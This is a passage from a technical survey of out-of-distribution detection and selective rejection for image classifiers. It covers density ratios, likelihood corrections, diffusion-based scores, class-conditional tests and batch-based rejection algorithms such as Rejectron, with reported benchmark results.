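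### Comparing two densities

Dividing one density by another removes the dependence on coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. This requires a second density q, which describes the unfamiliar inputs. In the waiting-time example, suppose that unfamiliar waits also follow an exponential distribution but with a mean of 2, so that q(x) = ½e^(−x/2). Then

p(x)/q(x) = 2e^(−x/2),

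and the ratio has the same value for a given wait whether one records it as x, u or z. It is lowest for long waits, so those are the ones to refuse. If unfamiliar waits instead have a mean of 0.1, the ratio is e^(9x)/10, and the system should refuse the shortest ones. The ordinary data are the same in both cases. What counts as unfamiliar depends on the alternative.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the ratio is the correct method in principle, and more than a repair for density. By a classical result of statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false rejection rate catches more inputs from q. The ratio also gives the probability that an input is unfamiliar. If a share α of all inputs comes from q, that probability is

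1 / ( 1 + (1 − α)/(α · R) ), with R = q(x)/p(x).

With α = 1%, an input that is 100 times denser under q than under p has about a 50% chance of being unfamiliar.

Low density is still a good sign of an outlier, as Zhang and Wischik point out. But finding outliers is a different task from deciding which of two distributions an input came from. The second distribution may produce no outliers, as with the bell-curve data that has a standard deviation of 0.9.

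The density rule is a ratio test with a constant q, an interpretation that goes back to Bishop. A constant q assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possible images. Images drawn this way look like random noise, which likelihood detects well. The assumption is poor for house numbers, grey squares and blurred photographs, which are far from evenly spread.

A ratio also solves the problem that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem identified. If r is the density of a second model, the average of log p − log r over new data from Q is D(Q‖r) − D(Q‖p). The entropy of Q cancels, so the result depends only on how well each model fits Q.

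The drawback is that someone has to choose q. According to *Machine Learning*, these methods work only if the assumed form of the unfamiliar data is realistic. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove a related limit on all tests that reduce an input to a single score. Apart from special cases, every such test does no better than chance at distinguishing some other distribution from the ordinary data, even if the score is calculated from the true density.

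We can construct such a distribution for the density score by taking samples from a two-dimensional bell curve and moving each one around the centre, at a constant distance, until it reaches a diagonal line. The new points all lie on one line, but their densities have the same distribution as before, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can detect the change. A test that checks whether the two coordinates are equal would detect it, but would fail on other distributions.

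This means that no single threshold can catch every kind of strange input, foreseen or unforeseen. This limit matters most when there is an attacker, who can choose the unfamiliar distribution after the designer has chosen the test.

### Which explanations are compatible

The explanations conflict most over whether the true distribution of photographs gives house numbers any density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath hold that it gives them none, so a model that assigns them high density must have estimated the density wrongly. Typicality can explain the reversal in a perfect model only if house numbers lie within the distribution. Le Lan and Dinh also assume that the density is positive everywhere. The estimation-error account is more plausible, although nobody can check it directly.

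Typicality and estimation error are compatible explanations if typicality describes only the trained model. Nalisnick and colleagues defined their test by the model's typical set, and later researchers applied the idea to the data. If a model wrongly gives house numbers too much density, they will be atypical under that model. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the cases where the test works.

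The thin-region account is also compatible with estimation error, despite the disagreement over whether to call the model a poor fit. It shows how a model can assign a badly wrong density to a region without generating samples from it, and the bias towards local pixel patterns may explain why this error occurs on smooth images. The entropy formula is compatible with all of these accounts because it holds for both good and bad models.

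Better density models might therefore solve the problem of house numbers, if training can remove the error. They would still not make density a measure of familiarity among inputs that belong to the distribution, because their ranking by density depends on the choice of coordinates. These inputs include on-manifold adversarial examples.

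## Density scores corrected for these failures

Researchers have proposed many corrections to the density score, and several of the newer ones detect images of house numbers almost perfectly with a model trained on CIFAR-10. Images that resemble the training data remain hard to detect, and researchers disagree about whether a better density model makes a better detector. All these scores are meant to detect inputs from outside the data distribution, so even a perfect one would accept inputs from inside it that the classifier gets wrong.

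### Comparing the likelihood with a baseline

Generative models tend to give smooth images high likelihoods, almost regardless of their training data. A likelihood ratio is meant to cancel this bias by subtracting the image's log-likelihood under a second, "background" model that shares it. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 version whose background model is trained on images with altered pixels.

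The complexity correction, also from 2019, replaces the background model with an ordinary image compressor. Bomatter and colleagues calculated it as

score = bits per dimension under the model − bits per dimension of the PNG file,

where a high score means that the image is unfamiliar. Under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow, house numbers need 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 photographs. The correction puts the two datasets in the right order, on average, if PNG saves more than that on house numbers.

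Later tests of these methods gave very different results. Bomatter and colleagues found that the complexity correction raised the AUC for house numbers from 0.105 to 0.782 with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 0.179 to 0.077 with a model trained on CelebA faces. Kim and Yoon measured 0.800 for CelebA and house numbers with a different flow. For likelihood ratios on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.299, while Kim and Yoon measured 0.851.

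The corrections can also worsen detection where plain likelihood works well. A flow that Kamkari and colleagues trained on house numbers detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUC of 0.987. The complexity correction reduced this to 0.771 and the likelihood ratio to 0.302. Photographs make large PNG files, so subtracting the file size makes them look more familiar. The complexity correction therefore improves detection of foreign images that are simpler than the training data but worsens it for more complex ones.

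### Adding a second measurement

A density-of-states test checks how common an image's likelihood is among ordinary images, instead of how high it is. The method of Morningstar and colleagues works as follows for a flow:

1. Calculate three statistics for each training image: the log-likelihood, the log density of the point to which the flow maps the image, and the volume term.
2. Fit a one-dimensional density to each statistic.
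3. Find the density of each of the new image's three values, and add up the logarithms.
4. Refuse the image if the sum is too low.

An unusually high likelihood now counts against an image, as it does in the typicality test. The two extra statistics can also flag an image whose total likelihood is ordinary only because one part is unusually high and the other unusually low. They added little. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.802 for detecting house numbers, compared with 0.790 for the typicality test. For CelebA faces, the AUC was 0.432, which is worse than chance.

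Kamkari and colleagues address a different fault, high density in a region too thin to hold much probability. Their double threshold accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough. With a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the independent directions in which a small step in the flow's Gaussian latent space noticeably changes the image. With a diffusion model, they make many slightly noisy copies of the image and look at the model's corrections, which should point straight back to the manifold. They then estimate the dimension by subtracting the number of independent directions the corrections span from the total number in image space.

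This raised the AUC for CIFAR-10 and house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936 with a flow, and from 0.064 to 0.944 with a diffusion model. It also kept the AUC at 0.987 in the reverse direction, because it still rejects images with low likelihood. But the CIFAR-10 models reached only 0.655 and 0.648 on CelebA faces.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false rejection rate, and the researchers' AUC uses whichever pair catches the most foreign images. A designer without foreign images can't tell which pair that is.

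### New ways to read a generative model

In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues proposed a score that doesn't use the likelihood at all. A perfectly trained flow turns an ordinary CIFAR-10 image into 3,072 independent draws from a standard bell curve. A single image therefore provides a large sample, and standard statistics can test whether it fits the curve. The method makes two checks:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the spread of the 3,072 values with the bell curve. It reacts to a wrong mean, variance or shape.
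- The power spectrum shows how strongly the values vary at each frequency. For independent noise, the spectrum's standard deviation equals its mean, and repeating patterns push the ratio above 1.

The method ranks each result against those of held-out ordinary images and uses the more suspicious of the two ranks as the score. The point with one large coordinate and 3,071 zeros passes the typicality test, but the Anderson–Darling statistic would immediately detect it.

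With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.946 for house numbers but only 0.671 for faces. With a model trained on faces, it was 0.910 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.986 for house numbers. The method also detected corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs with an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.59 for likelihood, but its AUC was only 0.60 for changes in contrast. Large plain backgrounds remain visible in the noise, so the method scores some ordinary photographs as highly anomalous.

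Diffusion models offer another signal, the error they make when they restore a noisy image. In November 2026, Javid and colleagues explained why this error can also rank foreign images as more familiar than ordinary ones. Suppose ordinary data lie at −1 and +1, and foreign data at 0. Heavy noise hides where an input came from, so the model's best estimate is always close to 0. The error is therefore smaller for foreign data than for ordinary data.

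The model's uncertainty is still informative in this example, because it is greatest halfway between the two ordinary values. Javid and colleagues prove this for ordinary data on two parallel sheets and foreign data midway between them. The uncertainty is related to how strongly the model's output reacts to small changes in its input. Their method, DUO, measures this reaction inside the network, where later layers can't weaken it. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how an internal layer responds, and adds up the three strongest components of the response. The final score is

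γ · (restoration error) + (1 − γ) · (sensitivity),

after rescaling both parts to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary images. The researchers choose the layer by rotating and flipping ordinary images as stand-ins for foreign ones, and they set γ without any foreign data.

Across twelve dataset pairs made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, DUO averaged an AUC of 0.897. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 0.838 and took 9.48 seconds per image, while DUO took 0.28 seconds.

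### Borrowing features from a classifier

Another approach estimates density over the features that a classifier computes just before it assigns a label, instead of over pixels. These features should reflect what an image shows more than how smooth it is. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 and used its density as the score, with no further correction.

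This fixed the best-known failure. With training on CIFAR-10, the AUC for house numbers was 0.933. The average AUC across the foreign datasets closest to CIFAR-10 was 0.873, compared with 0.906 for the best competing method on the same features. With training on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the average for nearby datasets fell to 0.522, barely better than chance. The researchers suspect that their diffusion model was too small or trained too briefly.

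Kim and Yoon (February 2026) also use a classifier's features, but only to decide how much noise to add to an image before a flow measures its likelihood. Their method relies on the observation that noise removes the unfair likelihood advantage of low-entropy images. It uses a network pretrained on ImageNet to compare an image's features with those of all training images. If the highest similarity is λ, the method adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ). This standard deviation is about 10 colour levels out of 255 for an image with a similarity of 0.9, and about 41 for one with a similarity of 0.6.

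For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the AUC rose from 0.026 to 0.992, but the similarity λ alone had an AUC of 0.995. In a variant where the flow received only random noise instead of the image, with the strength of the noise depending on λ, the AUC was 0.994. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the pretrained network, and the flow mostly converts the amount of noise back into a score.

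Kim and Yoon tried to show that the flow can add something beyond λ. They replaced λ with random numbers that separated the two datasets only moderately, with an AUC of about 0.76, and the full method then reached an AUC between 0.785 and 0.819. However, they used a flow trained on house numbers, whose plain likelihood already had an AUC of at least 0.995 on the same pairs. Adding the random numbers made the flow's score much worse, so the test doesn't show that the method repairs a likelihood that fails.

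### Pairs that remain hard

The table compares the methods on four dataset pairs, with the training data named first. A dash means that the paper's main comparison does not include that pair.

| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CelebA faces | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Extra information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamkari and colleagues, flow | 0.936 | 0.655 | – | – | None |
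| Järve and colleagues | 0.933 | – | 0.865 | 0.731 | A classifier trained on labels |
| Kim and Yoon | 0.992 | 0.983 | – | – | A network pretrained on ImageNet |
| Bomatter and colleagues | 0.946 | 0.671 | – | – | None |
| Javid and colleagues | 0.986 | 0.872 | 0.876 | 0.657 | None |

Images of house numbers are now easy to detect, at least for models trained on CIFAR-10. Faces are harder unless the method can use a network trained on a much larger collection of photographs. Training on CIFAR-100 makes detection especially difficult, because the dataset has 100 classes and its photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. DUO also had an AUC of only 0.544 for faces when trained on CIFAR-100.

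The figures for faces depend on how researchers resize the images. CelebA photographs are larger than CIFAR-10 ones, and enlarging the small images makes them blurry, which is easy to detect. Bomatter and colleagues point out that Heng and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.999 on this pair when the small images were enlarged, but 0.502 when the large ones were reduced. Javid and colleagues list an AUC of 0.885 for the same method. A near-perfect result on datasets of different resolution may therefore reflect the resizing more than the content of the images.

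### Whether a better density model is a better detector

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that better scores of this kind won't solve the problem. Like Zhang and Wischik, they say the right score also depends on how common an input is among foreign data.

They illustrate this with ordinary data that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data that follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density from a perfect model of the ordinary data, also centred on 0, has an AUC of 0.855. If the model is wrongly centred on −1, the AUC rises to 0.919, and it approaches 0.921 as the centre moves further left. A model centred far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they lie, which is the best possible test here.

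The worse model detects better because its centre happens to be shifted away from the foreign data. If the foreign data are centred on −2 instead, the perfect model still has an AUC of 0.855, but the one centred on −1 has exactly 0.5. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee the best detection, but this example is no reason to prefer a bad fit when the foreign data are unknown.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. They fitted a Gaussian to each class in the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with spherical ones. At every step, the fit got worse and detection improved. Among flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those that assigned higher likelihoods to faces weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs.

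They also object to using a classifier's features, which may lack the information a detector needs. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, because its task did not require it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUC of only 0.537. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on both ordinary and foreign features from a very large network, pretrained on images from across the internet. It still had more than 5% error on a difficult ImageNet test. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

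Work by Järve and colleagues suggests a partial reply. They prove that ranking inputs by density gives the highest possible AUC if the foreign data are uniform. More generally, this ranking is optimal whenever the ratio q/p of foreign to ordinary density falls as p rises.

The bell curves in 3,072 dimensions can meet this condition or fail it. If ordinary data have a standard deviation of 1 and foreign data have one of 1.1, the ratio falls as p rises, so density is the best score even though the foreign data aren't uniform. If the foreign data have a standard deviation of 0.9, the ratio rises with p, so the best detector refuses the inputs with the highest density and the density rule ranks inputs in exactly the wrong order.

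Järve and colleagues suspect that some change of coordinates always makes the foreign data uniform. In the waiting-time example with unfamiliar waits of mean 2, recording each wait as 1 − e^(−x/2) does this. The density of ordinary waits in the new coordinate is 2e^(−x/2), which is the ratio p/q from before. But finding this coordinate requires knowing q. The reply therefore shows when density is the right score, but the designer must still specify something about the foreign data, as Li and colleagues describe.

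Their experiments also give mixed evidence on whether a better fit helps. On the CIFAR datasets, the diffusion model detected foreign images better than simpler density models did. On the ImageNet subset, a single bell curve had an AUC of 0.709 for nearby datasets, compared with 0.522 for the diffusion model. The single bell curve also beat a mixture of bell curves in five of six comparisons, although a mixture is more flexible and should normally fit at least as well.

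### Foreign datasets and chosen errors

The main experiments on the repairs from 2024 to 2026 use corrupted images or datasets the model wasn't trained on, and none includes adversarial inputs. The repaired scores may well catch adversarial examples that leave the data distribution, but these experiments don't test that, and attackers who knew how earlier detectors worked have defeated most of them.

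Density scores based on a classifier's features can also miss the classifier's confident mistakes. The classifier chooses its label from those features, so a confident mistake usually means that the image has features typical of the wrong class. If a picture of a ship has the features of a truck, the score may rate it as an ordinary truck.

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) found that even a good detector does little about errors on ordinary data. Their classifier labels recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal. When they added copies of the recordings with the wrong sampling rate, its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.5%. The noise test of Bomatter and colleagues then rejected about half of all inputs, which brought accuracy back only to 80.7%.

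On the unaltered recordings, the same filter refused 1.5% of inputs and raised accuracy only from 80.5% to 80.8%. About 18.9% of the recordings were both accepted and misclassified, and a filter that refuses only 1.5% could have lowered this to 18.0% at best. Bomatter and Gouk found lower accuracy among the 1% of unaltered recordings with the most extreme scores, but the score was little help in predicting accuracy on the rest.

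Even a detector that perfectly separated every foreign dataset would provide no basis for rejecting the recordings that cause these errors, because those recordings come from the data distribution. An attacker who finds one does not need to disguise it.

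## What rejection can do when errors look ordinary

If a system could identify the ordinary-looking inputs its classifier gets wrong, it could refuse them with very little loss. The fourth premise, that refusal can't help against such inputs, is therefore too strong. Density doesn't identify these inputs, but it can help to look at how typical an input is of its predicted class and which other inputs arrive with it.

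### Refusing exactly the errors

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the points on the inner of the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. A density threshold can't single out these errors, but a system that refused exactly the error set E would accept no errors, and its false rejection rate on that sphere would be only 1%. An attacker who kept submitting the same misclassified point would be refused every time.

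The difficulty is knowing where E is. With two classes, a system that knew E exactly would have no reason to refuse inputs, because it could reverse the classifier's answer on E and always be right. Refusal is useful when the designer knows less, for example when they know only a region that contains all the errors along with some correctly classified inputs. Rejecting such a region five times as large as E would stop every error but cause 5% false rejections.

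### The price of refusing altered inputs

Even a perfect refusal region gives an attacker something to exploit. By the isoperimetric inequality behind the spheres theorem, the share of the sphere within a distance ε of E is at least about

Φ(ε·√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))).

With ε = 0.2, n = 500 and μ(E) = 1%, this is Φ(0.2·√500 − 2.33), or about 98%. An attacker who can move a point by 0.2 can therefore push nearly every point into the refused region, and a move of 0.1 is enough for about 46% of them. Without refusal, the same moves would have produced wrong answers instead of missing ones.

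Whether refusing to answer helps depends on who needs the answer. If a spammer alters a picture and the content filter refuses it, the spammer gains nothing. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that refuses to read a tampered speed-limit sign and may need a human to take over. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who trigger refusals on purpose to degrade a system or make it unavailable.

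Many studies count every refusal of an altered input as a success, which can hide refusals of inputs that have barely changed. Chen and colleagues examined CCAT, a method that trains a classifier to have low confidence on adversarial inputs so that it can refuse them. On MNIST, it refused only 1.82% of clean digits. Its robust accuracy was 75.50% when each pixel could change by up to 0.4 and refusals counted as successes. But for 99.30% of the digits, it refused at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, or about 5 of 255 levels.

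They propose charging for such refusals. In one version, refusing an altered input counts as an error if the change is no larger than a·ε, where a is between 0 and 1, and costs nothing if the change is between a·ε and the attacker's limit ε. They then take any two-class classifier and make it refuse all inputs within b·ε of its border. The share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error is at most the original classifier's error rate under attacks of size

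max(a + b, 1 − b) · ε.

If only refusals of unaltered inputs count (a = 0), setting b to ½ reduces this size to ε/2, so refusal doubles the change the system can withstand. If refusals count for changes up to half the limit (a = ½), the best choice of b reduces it to ¾·ε. If refusals always count, refusal brings no gain.

Tramèr (2022) proves a more general result with the same factor of two in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size ε can build a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2, by searching within ε/2 of each rejected input for an accepted one and copying its label. The search is usually too slow to run, but the proof is still useful for checking published claims. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined would have implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

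This result limits what refusal can add against small changes. It doesn't apply to an attacker who submits arbitrary inputs.

### Density within the predicted class

If a classifier mistakes an ordinary photograph of a ship for a truck, the photograph may be typical of the data as a whole but very unlikely as a picture of a truck. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, turned this into a test. They fit a generative model to inputs and labels together, and refuse x if

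log p(x, f(x)) < λ,

where f(x) is the predicted label. Each label has its own threshold λ, which depends on the average and spread of the log density among training examples with that label.

The overall density of an input x is the sum of p(x, y) over all labels y. The ordinary density rule accepts an on-manifold error because most of that sum comes from the true label. The new test uses only the term for the predicted label. With exact densities, it would catch every error on the spheres, because each class has zero density on the other class's sphere.

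The catch is that anyone who has these densities can classify with them. By Bayes' rule, as *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) sets out,

p(y | x) = p(x | y)·p(y) / Σ p(x | y′)·p(y′),

with the sum running over all labels y′. If the densities are accurate, choosing the most probable label is the best possible classifier, and the original one is unnecessary. If they are inaccurate, the test makes mistakes of its own. It can still help if it fails on different inputs from the classifier, but an informed attacker will look for inputs on which both fail.

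Li and colleagues use one generative model both to classify inputs and to reject them. The model chooses the label under which the input has the highest density, so when that label is wrong, the test catches the mistake only if even that density is unusually low. They argue that an accurate model will accept an unambiguous input only when its label is right. That is true, but the designer doesn't have an accurate model.

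In 2019, such models classified photographs poorly. Two of the researchers' designs classified fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a much deeper PixelCNN reached 72.4%. The researchers therefore ran their photograph tests on an easier task, telling airplanes from frogs, on which their models were more than 90% accurate. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector.

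### Why the label hardly affects the density

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2020), Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues tested informed attackers and explained why class-conditional models are hard to train. Identifying one of ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits, while their flow needed about 3.5 bits per dimension, or more than 10,000 bits in total, to encode a CIFAR-10 photograph. A model can therefore ignore the label almost entirely and still have a nearly perfect likelihood.

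In experiments on CIFAR-10, a Glow model trained only for likelihood classified 56.8% of photographs correctly. Adding a classification objective and changing the model's design raised accuracy to 84.0% but made the likelihood slightly worse.

A density threshold is also undermined by how little the label affects the density. A model is 99.999% sure of a photograph's class if the density under that class is about a million times higher than under each of the other nine. That factor is only 20 bits, and the densities of ordinary photographs differ by much more. The density of a ship photograph under the class "truck" can therefore be well within the normal range for trucks. Fetaya and colleagues confirmed this on test images, where the density under the leading wrong label did not stand out even when the model was confident of the right one. Comparing the two densities would reveal the error,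 but that comparison is how the model classifies images in the first place.

The CIFAR-10 threshold used for the attacks was so strict that it refused 21.4% of ordinary test photographs. A gradient attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector still succeeded on at most 6% of photographs. The boundary attack, which uses only the system's answers, succeeded on all of them. It starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves towards the target image while keeping the wrong label and staying accepted. On MNIST, the boundary attack never succeeded, but the gradient attack succeeded on 14% to 17% of digits.

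To find out why, the researchers gradually blended pairs of images from different classes. Only 0.5% of 1,487 MNIST pairs stayed above the threshold throughout, so an attacker moving between digits would normally have to cross a region the detector rejects. All the blends from 1,179 CIFAR-10 pairs stayed above it, and on average the model gave them slightly higher likelihoods than real photographs. When they put MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, the model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but the likelihood of the blends no longer dropped. The cause is therefore variation unrelated to the class.

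A better fit would help in practice, but Fetaya and colleagues proved that even a nearly perfect fit guarantees nothing. Their counterexample is easiest to follow with numbers, here in 3,072 dimensions:

- Class A has 99.9% of its inputs in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.01, and the other 0.1% in the ball inside the shell.
- Class B has one in ten million of its inputs in the same ball, and the rest in a distant shell.
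- The model is exact for class B, but treats class A as uniform over the ball and the thin shell together.

An input in the ball has a 99.99% probability of belonging to class A. But in so many dimensions, the ball has only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the combined volume of the ball and thin shell, so the model labels inputs there "B", at odds of nearly two million to one.

An attacker can move almost any input of class A into the ball with a step of at most 0.01. This raises the density the model assigns to the input, so neither a density threshold nor the class-conditional test can detect the attack. Yet the model's average log density on real data is only about 0.01 below the best possible value.

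Newer systems use diffusion models in the same role. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how they add noise to an image many times, remove it once for each possible class, and choose the class with the smallest error. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of classes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) cites evidence that these classifiers resist adversarial attacks, but notes that the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on adversarial training.

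### What a detector can learn from ordinary data alone

Class-conditional tests, like density rules, learn only from ordinary data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied when a detector can learn to recognise foreign inputs this way. They proved that it can't always do so, even when ordinary and foreign inputs never coincide and a perfect rule therefore exists.

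Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every foreign input is the same number in that range. No amount of ordinary data will reveal which number it is. If a share s of all inputs is foreign, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below s(1 − s) for every pair of distributions. With 10% foreign inputs, this bound is 9%, only slightly lower than the 10% error rate from accepting everything.

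Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions:

- If foreign inputs are always more than a known distance from all ordinary ones, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example and refuse the rest.
- If there is a known limit on how sharply the density of ordinary data can change, a detector can estimate the density and accept the regions where it is high enough. This gives the density rule a theoretical justification.

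In both cases, the designer can say in advance how many examples are enough only if the ordinary data lie within a region of known size.

These positive results require that the rejected inputs lie outside the data distribution, so they don't cover errors on it. But the example of the single number suggests that comparing test inputs with each other could provide more information, since anyone who looked at a hundred of them together would notice that ten were identical.

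### Looking at the test inputs together

Goldwasser and colleagues build on the idea that inputs can look normal individually but suspicious as a group, as when an attacker finds one error and submits it repeatedly.

Their simplest example is a classifier that has to learn an interval on a line, where numbers inside the interval are positive and all others are negative. Suppose all the training examples are negative. If the interval exists, it must fit into one of the gaps between neighbouring training examples, but nobody knows which. A system can refuse to classify the test inputs in any gap that contains more than k of them, and label all other inputs negative. It then makes at most k errors, because all the positive inputs are in one gap.

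Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this to other kinds of classifier. It needs n labelled training inputs, n unlabelled test inputs, and a class C of functions that includes the true labelling. The steps are:

1. Choose a classifier h from C that fits all the training labels.
2. Search C for a function c that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the still accepted test inputs as possible.
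3. If they disagree on no more than a share ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, refuse every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Few errors remain when the algorithm stops, because the true labelling is itself in C and agrees with h on the training inputs. If accepted inputs that h got wrong made up more than a share ε of the test inputs, the true labelling would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

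It also refuses few ordinary inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. No round refuses a training input, because c and h agree on those. New ordinary inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so a rule built from so few functions is unlikely to refuse many of them.

### The guarantee and its limits

The exact bound depends on the VC dimension d of the class C, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in C can label in every possible way. For straight-line boundaries in a plane, for example, d is 3. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that the system accepts and misclassifies and the share of ordinary inputs that it refuses are both at most

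ε* = √( (2d/n)·log₂(2n) ) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ).

The attacker may know the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and may replace any number of test inputs with anything. With d = 10 and a million inputs of each kind, the bound is about 2%. The designer can also trade errors against false rejections. In this example, limiting errors to 1% raises the bound on false rejections to about 4%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general. For every d, there is a class of functions and a pair of distributions for which the expected sum of the two rates is at least

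K·√(d/n),

where K is a constant. Rejectron matches this up to a logarithmic factor. In ordinary learning, where test inputs come from the training distribution, the error falls roughly in proportion to d/n. Halving the error there takes about twice as much data, but halving Rejectron's bound takes about four times as much. A second lower bound shows that extra training data can't make up for a shortage of unlabelled test inputs.

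The guarantee limits the share of errors in the whole batch, so it protects against an attacker who floods the system but not against one who needs a single error. With a bound of 2% and a batch of a million, up to 20,000 errors may pass. If an attacker submits 500,000 copies of a misclassified image, the system will refuse nearly all of them, but 10,000 copies may all get through.

The bound is also of little use for large neural networks. If d is a million, getting the bound down to 10% takes about 7 billion labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones. For such networks, the evidence for using the whole batch has to come from experiments.

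### The handwriting experiment

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters from EMNIST. The adversarial test set had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary letters. The attacker made the other half from only eight images, one misclassified example of each letter, by copying each image 3,000 times and changing a single pixel in every copy by at most 4 of 256 levels.

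The researchers compared two ways of refusing. One was SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from ordinary data when to refuse. It made almost no errors on ordinary letters, but its reported error rate on the adversarial test was 76.78%. That figure is too high for the test as described, because SelectiveNet refused 24% of the images and only half of all images were adversarial, so errors could make up at most about 66% of those it accepted. The method still failed badly, as the researchers expect of any method that ignores the test batch.

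The other method was a simplified form of URejectron, a version of their algorithm that needs no training labels. They trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and refused to classify any image that it confidently identified as a test image. The second classifier easily recognised the thousands of near-identical copies. With a suitable threshold, the system refused few ordinary letters and made few errors on the rest.

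This is good evidence that repetition gives an attacker away, but the attack was very simple. The experiment did not include an attacker who submitted thousands of different errors, which would be harder to catch. The simplified method uses only one round and lacks the full algorithm's guarantee. A designer can measure false rejections on held-out ordinary images but needs test labels to measure the remaining errors, which makes the threshold harder to choose in practice.

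In a second test, uppercase letters replaced the adversarial copies. SelectiveNet did well without using the batch, with an error rate of 0.81%, and most of the images it refused were uppercase. Using the batch helped only when each harmful input looked ordinary on its own.

### What the guarantee costs

The most obvious drawback is that the system needs all the test inputs before it can decide which to refuse. This suits a platform that checks its images once a day and can remove some afterwards, but not a car that has to read a road sign immediately.

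The designer also has to know a class of functions that contains the true labelling. If the best function in the class still gets a share η of inputs wrong, no method can guarantee that errors and false rejections are both below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this limit is about 3.5%, so even a small mismatch weakens the best possible guarantee considerably.

The system may also refuse most of what it receives. The share of test inputs it refuses is at most the false rejection rate plus the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. If the distributions don't overlap, that distance is 1, so the bound allows the system to refuse everything. Refusing an attacker's inputs is harmless, but test data can also change for reasons unrelated to an attack. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where the training data underrepresent some groups of people, because those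 groups could then receive most of the refusals.

Step 2 can also take too long to compute. It requires the best-fitting function in the class, and finding that function is NP-hard even for very simple classes, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. They also studied the task of accepting or refusing the whole test set at once. If nothing is known about the training distribution, this is no easier to do efficiently than refusing individual inputs, because an efficient method for the first task can be turned into an efficient method for the second. If the learner can ask for the labels of chosen points, there is an efficient method for flat boundaries.

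Efficient methods also exist when the training distribution has a known, simple form. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives one for several classes of functions, including rules such as "(A and B) or (C and D)" on random bits. The method repeatedly searches for a polynomial that takes large values much more often on test inputs than on training inputs with the same predicted label, and rejects the inputs where the value is extreme. Photographs don't follow such a simple distribution, so the result is more a theoretical advance than a defence for image classifiers.

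### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) removes the need for a batch but requires feedback instead. Inputs arrive in a stream, and an attacker may insert any number of inputs among the ordinary ones. The system labels or refuses each input as it arrives. A wrong label always counts as a mistake, but a refusal counts as one only if the input was ordinary.

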